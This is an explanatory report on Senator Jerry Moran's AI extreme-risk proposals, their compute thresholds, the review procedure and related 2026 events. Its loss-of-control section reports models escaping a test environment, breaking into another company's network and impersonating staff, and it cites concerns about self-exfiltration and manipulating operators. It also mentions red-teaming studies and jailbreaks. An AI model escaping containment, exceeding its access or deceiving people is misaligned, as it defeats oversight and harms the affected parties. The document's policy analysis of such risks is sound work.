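# Senator Jerry Moran's proposals for federal oversight of extreme AI risks

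## Jerry Moran's three proposals and how they came about

Jerry Moran, a Republican senator from Kansas, backed three proposals on AI risks between November 2023 and December 2024. One deals with federal agencies' own use of AI. The other two deal with what their sponsors call extreme risks, meaning the chance that a very capable AI model helps someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Congress has enacted none of them.

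Moran sits on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which received the most detailed of the three proposals. He also chairs the appropriations subcommittee that funds the Commerce Department, which would do much of the proposed work. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported in November that the Republicans are about to lose their Senate majority. Because the majority party holds the chairs, Moran will probably give up his in January 2027.

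Two other Republicans in Congress have names similar to Jerry Moran's. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas wrote the AI Incident Reporting Act of 2026, which would make developers of the most advanced models tell the Commerce Department when a model shows dangerous capabilities or when a safety incident or security breach occurs, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio sits on the Commerce Committee with Jerry Moran.

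### The proposals in order

Moran and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023 (S. 3205, "the agency bill") on 2 November 2023. It would require federal agencies to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) when they manage their own AI. NIST is the standards agency in the Commerce Department, and most of what it publishes is voluntary technical guidance. This includes its AI Risk Management Framework (the AI RMF) of January 2023, a guide to finding and managing the risks of an AI system. Congress had directed NIST to write the framework, but agencies did not have to use it, as *Sens. Moran, Warner Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023), from the Office of Senator Jerry Moran, pointed out.

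On 16 April 2024 Moran, Mitt Romney (a Utah Republican), Jack Reed (a Rhode Island Democrat) and Angus King (a Maine independent) published a two-page "Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks" ("the framework"). It called for a federal body to oversee the hardware, development and release of frontier models, the most advanced AI models of their time, so that developers would guard against misuse for weapons and cyberattacks. By the senators' account, the rules would have applied only to models that nobody had yet built.

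The framework distinguishes frontier models from ordinary ones mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve its outputs. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, so a bigger model or a longer training run raises the total. Developers can estimate this total before training begins, which makes it convenient for a law, although it measures danger only indirectly.

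The four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the framework into a bill on 19 December 2024. Their Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S. 5616, "the review bill") would create an office in the Commerce Department to review a frontier model's safeguards before its developer releases it. The office would also help developers with red-teaming, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to make a model produce harmful output or behave in unwanted ways. A red team testing for chemical risks might pose as would-be poisoners and keep rephrasing a request to see whether the model ever gives usable instructions.

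The framework is a statement of policy. The Senate cannot pass it into law as it stands, and it can leave hard choices open. The four senators did not settle which agency should do the overseeing, and they invited comments from industry and the public until 17 May 2024, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed. The review bill is a draft law, so it has to specify who must do what and with what penalties. It becomes binding if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

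A bill also lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The agency bill and the review bill both belonged to the 118th Congress, which ended on 3 January 2025. That gave the agency bill fourteen months to advance and the review bill fifteen days, over Christmas. The review bill never had a realistic chance of passing, and Romney, its lead sponsor, was about to retire. He offered the text as a "starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming Trump administration.

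### The case in the April 2024 letter

Romney, Reed, Moran and King gave their fullest explanation of why they wanted a law in the letter that went out with the framework. They addressed it to Chuck Schumer (then majority leader), Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, who led the Senate's AI working group. The group had spent a year educating senators about AI and was preparing a plan for legislation. The four senators accepted that the plan should deal with disinformation, fraud, bias and privacy, but asked that it also deal with catastrophic risks from weapons. The letter's text is in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from the Office of Senator Angus King.

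The senators based much of their case on official warnings. They wrote that the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had all stressed that advanced AI poses risks to national security, including the development of weapons. They said the same of senior officials at the Energy Department, Argonne National Laboratory, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Counterterrorism Center.

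In September 2023, a Homeland Security subcommittee heard that advanced models could help bring about extreme national security risks, and that the government might lack the authority to respond adequately. The point about authority matters most to the case for legislation, because a danger that existing law can handle needs no new statute. That same month, Rick Stevens of Argonne told the Energy and Natural Resources Committee that a handful of people with "sufficiently powerful AI tools" could secretly create a new kind of chemical, biological or cyber threat. He was talking about the future, and "sufficiently" leaves open how soon such tools might exist.

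The senators then cited Carnegie Mellon researchers, who had found that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could assist with biology and chemistry, and who had raised concerns about illicit uses of that help. They also cited work from the RAND Corporation, Gryphon Scientific, and people at MIT, Harvard, SecureBio and SecureDNA, which indicated that certain models could produce output useful for developing a bioweapon or carrying out a biological attack. In another study they cited, red-teamers got a language model to give instructions for a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The framework's four categories did not include radiological weapons, but the review bill added them.

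The senators conceded in their letter that a dedicated person, especially one with some expertise, could already find much of this information online, a point critics of such laws often make. The dirty-bomb study's author conceded the same about the first results. But the senators argued that the risk becomes clearer when one tool gathers the knowledge and gives it to non-experts who type simple prompts.

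Whether that reply succeeds depends on how much further a novice gets with a model than with a search engine and some patience. The senators reported no measurement of this difference. They summarised findings that models can produce dangerous text, which is a weaker result. A person with good instructions still needs materials and laboratory skill. This objection applies less to the cyber part of their case. The senators worried that models would help attackers write customised malware and automate attacks at greater scale and speed. The model would then do part of the attacker's work, so it would matter little whether the underlying knowledge was public. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, had warned that attackers would soon be able to do this.

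### Executive Order 14110 and the call for a permanent law

When the senators wrote their letter, the federal government already had a policy on these risks. President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three days before Moran and Warner introduced the agency bill. According to the letter, the order directed NIST to write guidance for evaluating AI-enabled cyber and biological harms, and the Energy Department to develop tools for judging whether a model's outputs could lead to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats.

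The order also required companies to report to the government. Developers had to inform the Commerce Department about the most advanced models, which the order initially defined by the same compute figure that the framework later used. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report it. Cloud providers had to report the largest training runs when the transaction involved a foreign person. None of these requirements gave an official the power to hold back a model.

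The senators asked Congress to consider "a permanent framework to mitigate extreme risks". They also wanted it to be the basis for international coordination, and cited a British government report that frontier AI would almost certainly keep lowering the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. They did not say what form the coordination should take.

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, nine months after the letter. The revocation supports the senators' point that an order is a weak foundation, since a president can undo a predecessor's order alone, while repealing a statute takes a vote of both chambers. It also showed that the new administration had little interest in this sort of policy, which made a statute harder to pass. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, later told a Commerce subcommittee that many had feared the order as an "over-regulatory, European styled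 approach" that would stifle start-ups and help China, according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026).

### Moran's own reasons

Moran briefly explained each proposal in its press release. In November 2023 he praised AI's potential to make government more efficient but said it would be "naïve to ignore the risks that accompany this emerging technology". He named data privacy and the difficulty of verifying AI-generated data as risks, and did not mention weapons or foreign adversaries. He argued that agencies should use NIST's "sensible guidelines" because companies were already using them. Warner put more stress on testing AI before use and monitoring it afterwards, in *Sens. Warner, Moran Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner.

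Moran first raised national security with the framework in April 2024, when he called the evolution of AI "an opportunity for U.S. innovation, efficiency and strategic advantage" and said the country must mitigate extreme risks that would threaten its security. He said the proposal was meant to begin a discussion about doing so while innovators could still "secure a competitive edge over our adversaries". In December he repeated the statement's first two sentences word for word but described the proposal differently. He said the senators had taken feedback from the technology industry, government and others, and he called the result "landmark legislation".

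In all three statements, Moran begins with the benefits of AI and treats risk as a reason to use it carefully. The two 2024 statements add the same three aims: protect national security, stay ahead of adversaries, and leave innovators room to work. These aims can conflict, because a review that delays an American release does not delay a Chinese one, but a release without review might give an adversary a dangerous tool. Moran did not say in either statement which aim should take priority.

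Romney and Reed at first described the risks more broadly than Moran did. In April 2024 Romney spoke of "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large"; Moran said nothing comparable. Reed mentioned ethical issues as well as security threats, spoke of "catastrophic challenges", and added, "We can't wait to act." By December both sounded more like Moran. Romney dropped the words about humanity and kept national security, and Reed spoke of adversaries who might exploit AI to threaten American security and leadership. The bill's new title also promised to preserve American dominance. The new wording may not mean that the senators' views had changed, since staff usually draft such quotations. An election had also just given the Republicans the White House and the Senate, so sponsors hoping for a hearing in 2025 had good reason to talk about dominance.

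### Votes and bills since January 2025

Moran's public record on AI since then is thin, and it includes no known statement on extreme risks. His best-known vote came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI from the Republican budget bill (Congressional Record, *Daily Digest*, 2025). Under the Senate's version of the moratorium, states that regulated AI could not draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). All 100 senators voted, and Insurance Journal identified Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only one who voted to keep the provision, so Moran voted to strike it.

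That vote is weak evidence of his views on federal oversight. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, presented the vote as a defence of state consumer protection laws. A senator could also have backed the amendment because he disliked tying broadband or infrastructure money to state AI policy, or because he wanted Congress to write national rules first.

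Moran's AI bills of 2026, both with Cantwell, concern training and education. The Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act of February would have the Commerce Department work with the Small Business Administration on training materials. At least a quarter of any grant money would go to small businesses in rural or underserved communities. In *Sens. Moran, Cantwell Introduce Legislation to Help Small Businesses Leverage AI Tools*, from the Office of Senator Jerry Moran, he said AI could "fill the gaps" where rural businesses lack staff and resources. The NSF AI Education Act of March would fund scholarships through the National Science Foundation, set up at least five AI centres at community colleges and vocational schools, and support a goal of educating at least a million workers in AI by 2030. In *Sens. Moran, Cantwell Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Bolster AI Education*,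 also from his office, he tied the bill to a strong economy and to "maintaining America's global leadership". In 2024 he had accompanied the point about leading other countries with a warning about security. He did not repeat that warning here, though a scholarship bill gives little occasion for one.

The only known addition from autumn 2026 is a vote on electricity costs. On 30 September, Moran and his fellow Kansas Republican Roger Marshall voted to advance a bill that would have utility regulators consider charging large power users, such as data centers, for the grid upgrades they need. The bill fell short, with 57 of the 60 votes required, according to Salina Post's *Despite Moran, Marshall's vote Data Center Bill falls short in Senate* (2026).

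## Which risks, models and computers are covered

The framework and the review bill apply nearly the same test to a model. Training must have taken more than 10^26 operations, and the model must be either general-purpose or built for a dangerous field. The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), held in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, lists those fields as bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity and nuclear development. The review bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), has a similar list that adds radioactive materials. It also requires the model to be "accessible to users in the United States".

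Neither proposal would cover a weather-forecasting model, even one trained with 10^27 operations, because its only use is not on the list. A small chatbot would also be exempt, regardless of what it could explain about nerve agents, because its training took too little compute.

The review bill's broad definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. A start-up that adapted a large open-source model for customer service might therefore have the same testing and security duties as the company that built it. That fits badly with the sponsors' statement elsewhere in the bill that new requirements should not "bar new entrants".

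Both texts provide for the threshold to change. The framework called for regular re-evaluation of the 10^26 figure but did not name anyone to do it. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would send Congress any recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, based on models' ability to pose the listed risks. Only Congress could make those changes, by passing another law. This stops an agency from widening its own powers but makes the definition slow to change. If the bill had become law on the day the senators introduced it, the first recommendation could have arrived as late as December 2026.

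### Data centres, chips and customers

Under the framework, companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware for AI would have had to report large purchases and heavy use and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. The senators did not set a cut-off but suggested the level in Executive Order 14110.

The review bill would create a register of data centres instead. Anyone who owns a centre with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second would have to report its location and their name, but not who uses the machines or what for. The figure comes from the executive order, which combined it with a networking speed above 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The bill mentions the same speed only as an example of what a data centre includes, so, read literally, it would also cover centres with slower connections.

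A centre at the register's threshold of 10^20 operations per second could train a frontier model at the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days at full theoretical speed. Real centres are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At 40% utilisation, the same run takes about 29 days.

Developers can wait longer than that. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI computing, estimates that training runs stop making economic sense after about nine months. Over nine months at 40% utilisation, a centre with little more than a tenth of the capacity that requires registration could reach 10^26 operations without appearing on the register. The register might also miss a run spread over several sites, because the bill counts only machines in the same place.

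The largest centres far exceed the threshold. One that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in a number format commonly used for training, so at 40% utilisation the centre could perform 10^26 operations in about four days.

The bill's know-your-customer rules would require cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips to identify and vet their customers, but only foreign ones. These companies would record each customer's name, internet address, place of use and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company), and would report transactions that might endanger national security.

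These rules are wider than the framework's because they set no minimum size for a cloud customer. As written, they would cover a small Canadian business renting a small server for its website. They are also narrower, because the bill treats any company organised under US law as American, whoever owns it. A foreign buyer could avoid the check by setting up an American subsidiary, which is the kind of arrangement that a question about beneficial owners should expose.

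### Duties during training

The framework would require developers to notify the government before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or leaks of the model.

The review bill keeps the last two duties and describes them in more detail. The new office in the Commerce Department would issue mandatory standards for red-teaming and related techniques, covering all of development from the selection of training data onward. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would set security standards to protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Developers would report how they had carried out both duties.

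The bill does not require developers to give notice before they start training a model, only when they want to deploy it. The Commerce Secretary could set deadlines that make the reports on red-teaming and security due during training. Since the register does not record what a data centre is used for, officials might first hear of a model when it is nearly ready for release.

The condition about American users adds to the problem. A model in training normally has no outside users, so a literal reading of the definition would exclude it, and the duties meant for the training period would begin only after training had ended. The same reading would exclude unreleased models from the review before release, since they are not yet accessible to the public.

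A court would probably reject such a self-defeating reading. The bill defines a developer to include someone "taking steps to initiate a training run", which makes sense only if the law can apply before a model is finished. Lawyers could also argue that the developer's own staff are users. Still, a company that trained a model only for internal use would have a decent argument that the law did not apply to it. According to the National Law Review, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, avoids the problem by covering anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Congress could easily fix the bill by adding "or intended to be accessible".

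### Whether 10^26 is still the right line

The framework's sponsors confined it to models "developed in the future". The first model known to have passed its threshold was Grok 3, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, ten months after the framework was published and one month after the review bill lapsed.

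Nobody has a reliable count for 2026, because many developers keep their compute figures private. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would be above the threshold by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (with a range of 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. A year later Sexton (2026) wrote in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that only a handful of models were believed to exceed it, but he was relying on Epoch AI's 2025 work. By December 2026, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put the leading models at about 10^27, ten times the threshold. The proposals would have covered no model that existed in 2024, but they would now cover the leading companies' main products.

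Critics disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, recommended lowering it. In its response to the framework, MIRI (2024) pointed out that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months as training methods improve. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in April 2024 would take about 6 × 10^24 by December 2026.

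The disagreement comes from two purposes. Raising the threshold over time keeps the law focused on the few most advanced models, while lowering it keeps the law focused on a fixed level of danger. The senators wanted both, because they wrote of "only the most advanced AI models" but based their case for a law on what a model could help a terrorist do, and an older model might be capable enough for that. The review bill is closer to the second purpose, since it would require the Commerce Secretary to base recommendations on capabilities.

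Training compute has also become a poorer guide to capability. In a joint article, Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which they believed OpenAI had made by giving GPT-4o extra training in step-by-step reasoning. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4o. Yet o1, which also had more time to reason before answering, scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, causes a similar problem because regulators usually count only the small model's own training.

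GPT-5 may have been below the threshold, although it scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's capability index than Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had improved on GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run. Epoch AI had estimated, with low confidence, that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations. A developer can also get more out of a finished model by letting it make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that this could give a model trained with 10^24 operations a capability that would otherwise need 10^26.

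Even so, compute is a practical measure because auditors can check it after training and it means the same thing at every company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore recommends that lawmakers, if they use it at all, use it as an inexpensive first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. The review bill uses it this way. A model above the threshold would still undergo an evaluation of its actual risks, so a harmless model would only face some unnecessary testing.

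A dangerous model below the bill's threshold would not be covered until Congress amended the law. European officials, as Sexton notes, can designate a model as a systemic risk case by case, even if it falls below the EU's own threshold of 10^25.

Specialised models are the most likely to escape coverage. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 operations in 2025 and found none, so the clause about models built for a dangerous field probably covered no biology models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a narrow system can be dangerous in its own field while doing badly on general tests, and suggests separate thresholds for particular risks. Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The senators adopted the order's general threshold but not its biological one, which is a strange choice in proposals so concerned with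 bioweapons.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a different test in its June policy framework (Anthropic, 2026). Under that framework, the law would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria every year. If dangerous models become cheaper to train, Anthropic would consider a threshold based directly on capabilities.

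The revenue and spending tests would exempt most start-ups, which the review bill does not do. They would also exempt a small laboratory with a dangerous model. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower compute threshold. He wrote in October that a draft bill he attributed to Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The higher threshold in Moran's proposals partly addresses that objection, though less so each year as training runs grow.

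### Loss of control

Both proposals cover misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. MIRI's main criticism was that they leave out harm a model might cause without a malicious user. Developers do not understand the inner workings of general-purpose models well enough to predict how they will behave in new situations. The resulting failures had been minor so far, such as Microsoft's Bing Chat threatening users in 2023, but MIRI expected them to become much more serious as models became able to act on their own. A model might attack other computers to get resources, copy itself out of its developer's control, or manipulate the people running it.

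If the danger lies in the model, it can arise before release. MIRI therefore asked for tests of autonomous behaviour from training onward, and for security measures to stop a model from escaping as well as from being stolen. It admitted that such tests are hard to design. Experts can test for misuse by picking a dangerous task and seeing whether a novice completes it with the model's help, but to test for autonomy they would have to find out everything the model might do. MIRI thought this difficulty was a reason to start the research early, though a sceptic could reply that Congress should not mandate a test that nobody knows how to run.

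The senators did not take up the suggestion. Under the review bill, the new office could require evaluations only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The office would also have to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and report to Congress within three years, then every two years. It could study loss of control as part of this work, but it could not require developers to test for the risk.

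The sponsors explained their restraint in the bill's opening section, writing that they wanted the government to address extreme risks while American companies kept their lead over foreign adversaries and new companies could still enter the market. A short list of risks serves that aim because it gives developers a predictable set of tests and stops officials from turning a security review into a general inspection. That is a good reason to exclude bias or misinformation, which other laws can address, but a weaker reason to exclude loss of control, which could be as catastrophic as the listed risks.

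Events in 2026 strengthened MIRI's case. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to, according to a letter from five Democratic senators published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). In October, AI agents in an outside evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. The senators' letter asked for a law on evaluating frontier models and supported action on "misalignment in the models themselves", meaning behaviour that departs from what developers intend. Warner, Moran's partner on the agency bill, signed the letter, but Moran did not. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia sought to add rules on containing models to a pending AI bill in the House.

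The review bill might have helped with cases like these, because breaking into a network is a cyber risk even when no person planned it. Its red-teaming standards could cover cyber risks from a model during development, so a willing official could have required developers to isolate their test systems. The evaluation before release would have been less useful, because it would measure how much a model adds to a person's ability to create a threat. A model with strong safeguards against malicious requests could pass and still break into a system nobody had asked it to attack.

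## How the government would decide whether a model may be released

The framework and the review bill would both have officials judge a frontier model before its release. Under the framework, a developer would need a licence, so a model could not be released if officials made no decision, whereas the review bill would allow its release unless an official prohibited it.

### Licences and who would issue them

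The licensing body would have considered only whether a model had sufficient safeguards against the four extreme risks. The licence would also have set how widely the developer could share the model. In the text that AGORA holds, the senators suggest that a low-risk model could get a licence for open-source release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers or have limited public use. (AGORA's database wrongly marks the framework as "enacted".)

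The tiers make sense because some releases are hard to undo. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and train the safeguards out of it. A model might be safe enough to offer through a website but too dangerous to publish. The senators did not explain how officials would measure a model's risk or where one tier would end and the next begin.

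The proposals gave Congress four options for who would make this decision. One was a new interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments jointly review foreign investments for national security risks. Another was the Commerce Department, which could use the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The third was the Energy Department, which had expertise in supercomputing, a network of national laboratories and long experience of handling classified information. Congress could also create a new agency, on the grounds that frontier models do not fit well into any existing agency's work.

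In the review bill, the sponsors chose Commerce but borrowed from the interagency option. A Senate-confirmed Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety would run the new office. Eight named bodies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each lend it at least one employee for at least a year. That would give Commerce some of the expertise it lacks, especially on nuclear weapons. One official would still make the decision, so the other agencies could advise against a release but not veto it. In a summary from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, the sponsors compared the evaluations to those of CFIUS but did not explain why they chose Commerce.

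### One model's path through the review

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell access to it. Under the U.S. Senate text of the review bill, the company would first run an evaluation the office has designed (the sponsors' summary calls it a "take-home test"). The evaluation measures whether the model can produce outputs that raise any of the bill's listed risks above a baseline. It can also cover the model's weights and the types of data used in training.

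The company then sends the results to the Under Secretary, with written notice that it wants to deploy the model. The Under Secretary decides whether to open a review. In a review, officials use standard scoring guides to judge whether the company has built in enough safeguards against dangerous outputs, and they can ask for more material. A very capable model could pass if it reliably refused dangerous requests.

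The office must finish the review within 90 days of accepting the notice and tell the company the result within another five. If the Under Secretary finds "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the office can prohibit deployment but must explain why. The company can then submit new material and ask for a re-review, which the office has to prioritise and finish within 90 days. The company can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

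A company that requested a re-review and then an appeal, each as soon as it could, might wait about 280 days for a final answer. The appeal would not be very independent, because the Secretary is the Under Secretary's superior and can decide as he or she "considers appropriate". The company could probably still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions.

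Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. The office could also fine anyone who broke a rule under the bill, including data-centre owners and chip sellers, up to $1 million a day. A company with revenue of $5 billion over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day. Such a company might accept the fine as a business expense, though its executives would be unlikely to risk prison.

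The bill authorises $50 million for the office but does not specify over what period. Congress would still have to provide the money in an appropriations bill. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules on appointments and pay, which would help it compete with AI companies for experts.

The weakest part of the procedure is that the company tests its own product. It has a reason not to test thoroughly, and a model may seem harmless because the testers failed to draw out what it can do. Although lying to a federal agency is already a crime, running a half-hearted test is not. The office could demand "additional materials", but the bill gives it no explicit right to run its own tests on the model.

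### The presumption of approval

In their summary, the sponsors promise a "presumption of approval". That phrase is not in the bill, but the procedure has much the same effect, since it is legal to deploy a model until the Under Secretary bans it.

The presumption may be stronger than the sponsors intended, because the bill sets no waiting period. Read literally, it would let a company release a model the day after submitting its results, while the review was still going on. A later ban could still cut off access to a model that ran on the company's servers, but it would come too late if the company had already published the weights.

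The Commerce Secretary could close this gap, because the bill lets the Secretary set timelines for the duties to evaluate and notify. A rule requiring notice 95 days before release would be enough. But every frontier model would then wait about three months unless the office cleared it sooner, and the presumption of approval would be much less useful to a company in a hurry. The wait could be longer if the 95 days began only when the office accepted the notice, since the bill sets no deadline for acceptance.

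The bill also has no clear procedure for problems discovered after a model's release. A review begins only when a company submits a notice or requests a re-review. If outsiders found a way past a model's safeguards six months after its release, the Under Secretary would have no express power to withdraw the model.

The bill defines deployment to include any access outside the developer's custody, which creates two smaller problems. A company that let outside experts red-team an unreleased model might already be deploying it. A ban would also block access for vetted customers, because the bill drops the framework's tiers and provides only for allowing or prohibiting deployment. Officials might still negotiate a limited release, much as CFIUS approves some investments with conditions.

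### Measuring baseline risk

The bill defines baseline risk as a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without access to a frontier model. A model that only repeats information already online does not add to that risk, so the company should pass.

The office would have to decide who that "person" is, because a trained virologist can do a great deal without a model and most people can do almost nothing. A model might save the virologist a month of reading and still leave a novice helpless, or it might help the novice but add little to what the virologist can already do. The baseline also includes help from any AI model below the compute threshold, so it rises as those models improve. A new frontier model could therefore look less dangerous than an equally capable one did a year earlier.

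Researchers can measure the added risk with a randomised trial that compares people who get help from a model with a baseline group who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a trial, in which 153 novices did biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

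That result is good evidence that models of that period could not quickly turn ordinary people into competent laboratory workers, but it does not show that the models had no effect. If 8 of 76 people in a trial of the same size succeeded without a model and 16 of 77 succeeded with one, the success rate would have roughly doubled, but the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The finding also does not carry over to later models, to people with some training or to cyberattacks.

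Laboratory trials take too long to repeat for every release. The office would probably need quicker tests, such as expert-written questions about why an experiment failed, with an occasional trial to check what the scores mean in practice. It would also have to decide how much added risk is too much, because the bill does not set a limit.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company that uses a model only internally would not have to run the evaluation or notify anyone, even if the bill covers the model, because internal use does not count as deployment under the bill. This omission may have seemed minor in 2024, since outsiders cannot easily misuse a model they cannot access.

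Under the review bill, a company could avoid review of its most dangerous model by keeping it for internal use. This gap looks more serious after Axios's November 2026 report, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. According to Axios, both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

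### Support and objections

Two groups that campaign for AI safety rules welcomed the bill. Jason Green-Lowe, the director of the Center for AI Policy, said in its *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) that the bill would provide "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". He liked that it combined business-friendly features, such as the 90-day deadline, with the threat of prison. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "a major step forward", according to MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*.

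"Little or no cost" understates the burden. Three months is a long time in this industry, and foreign rivals would not have to wait. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them if they clear a model that later helps someone make a weapon, but few people will notice the benefits lost if they block a harmless one. Large companies can also afford lawyers and testing teams more easily than start-ups.

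The sponsors addressed some of these concerns by limiting the review to the most advanced models and a short list of risks, giving the office a deadline, and requiring it to justify a ban. These provisions make the bill less restrictive than the framework's licence, under which officials could have blocked a release by not making a decision.

The process could also be abused for political ends. The president would choose the Under Secretary, and the Secretary of Commerce would hear appeals without a set standard. An administration feuding with a company could use a vague finding about national security to hold back its product. The required explanation would make this harder, especially if the company went to court.

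### What the government did in 2026

The Trump administration began intervening in releases in 2026 without a law like the review bill. Executive Order 14409 asks developers to show the government powerful new models before release. It sets up a voluntary 30-day review window but gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

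On 12 June the Commerce Department used a rare export-control authority to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which by later accounts was a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. This account comes from the five Democratic senators' letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office. OpenAI also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

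The five senators accepted that the security concern might have been real but objected to the secrecy. They warned that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available may switch to Chinese ones. They asked the administration what standards it used, what evidence companies could offer and how companies could appeal. The review bill has at least rough answers to those questions. But it would have been little use in June, because both models were already available and the bill has no procedure for recalling one. An appeal under it could also take 90 days, whereas Anthropic and the department settled the matter in 18.

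Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* described the June interventions as "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The group now wants any federal law to include evaluation that continues after release and independent checks on developers, which the government would carry out until a private market for them exists. The review bill it praised in 2024 would probably meet neither condition.

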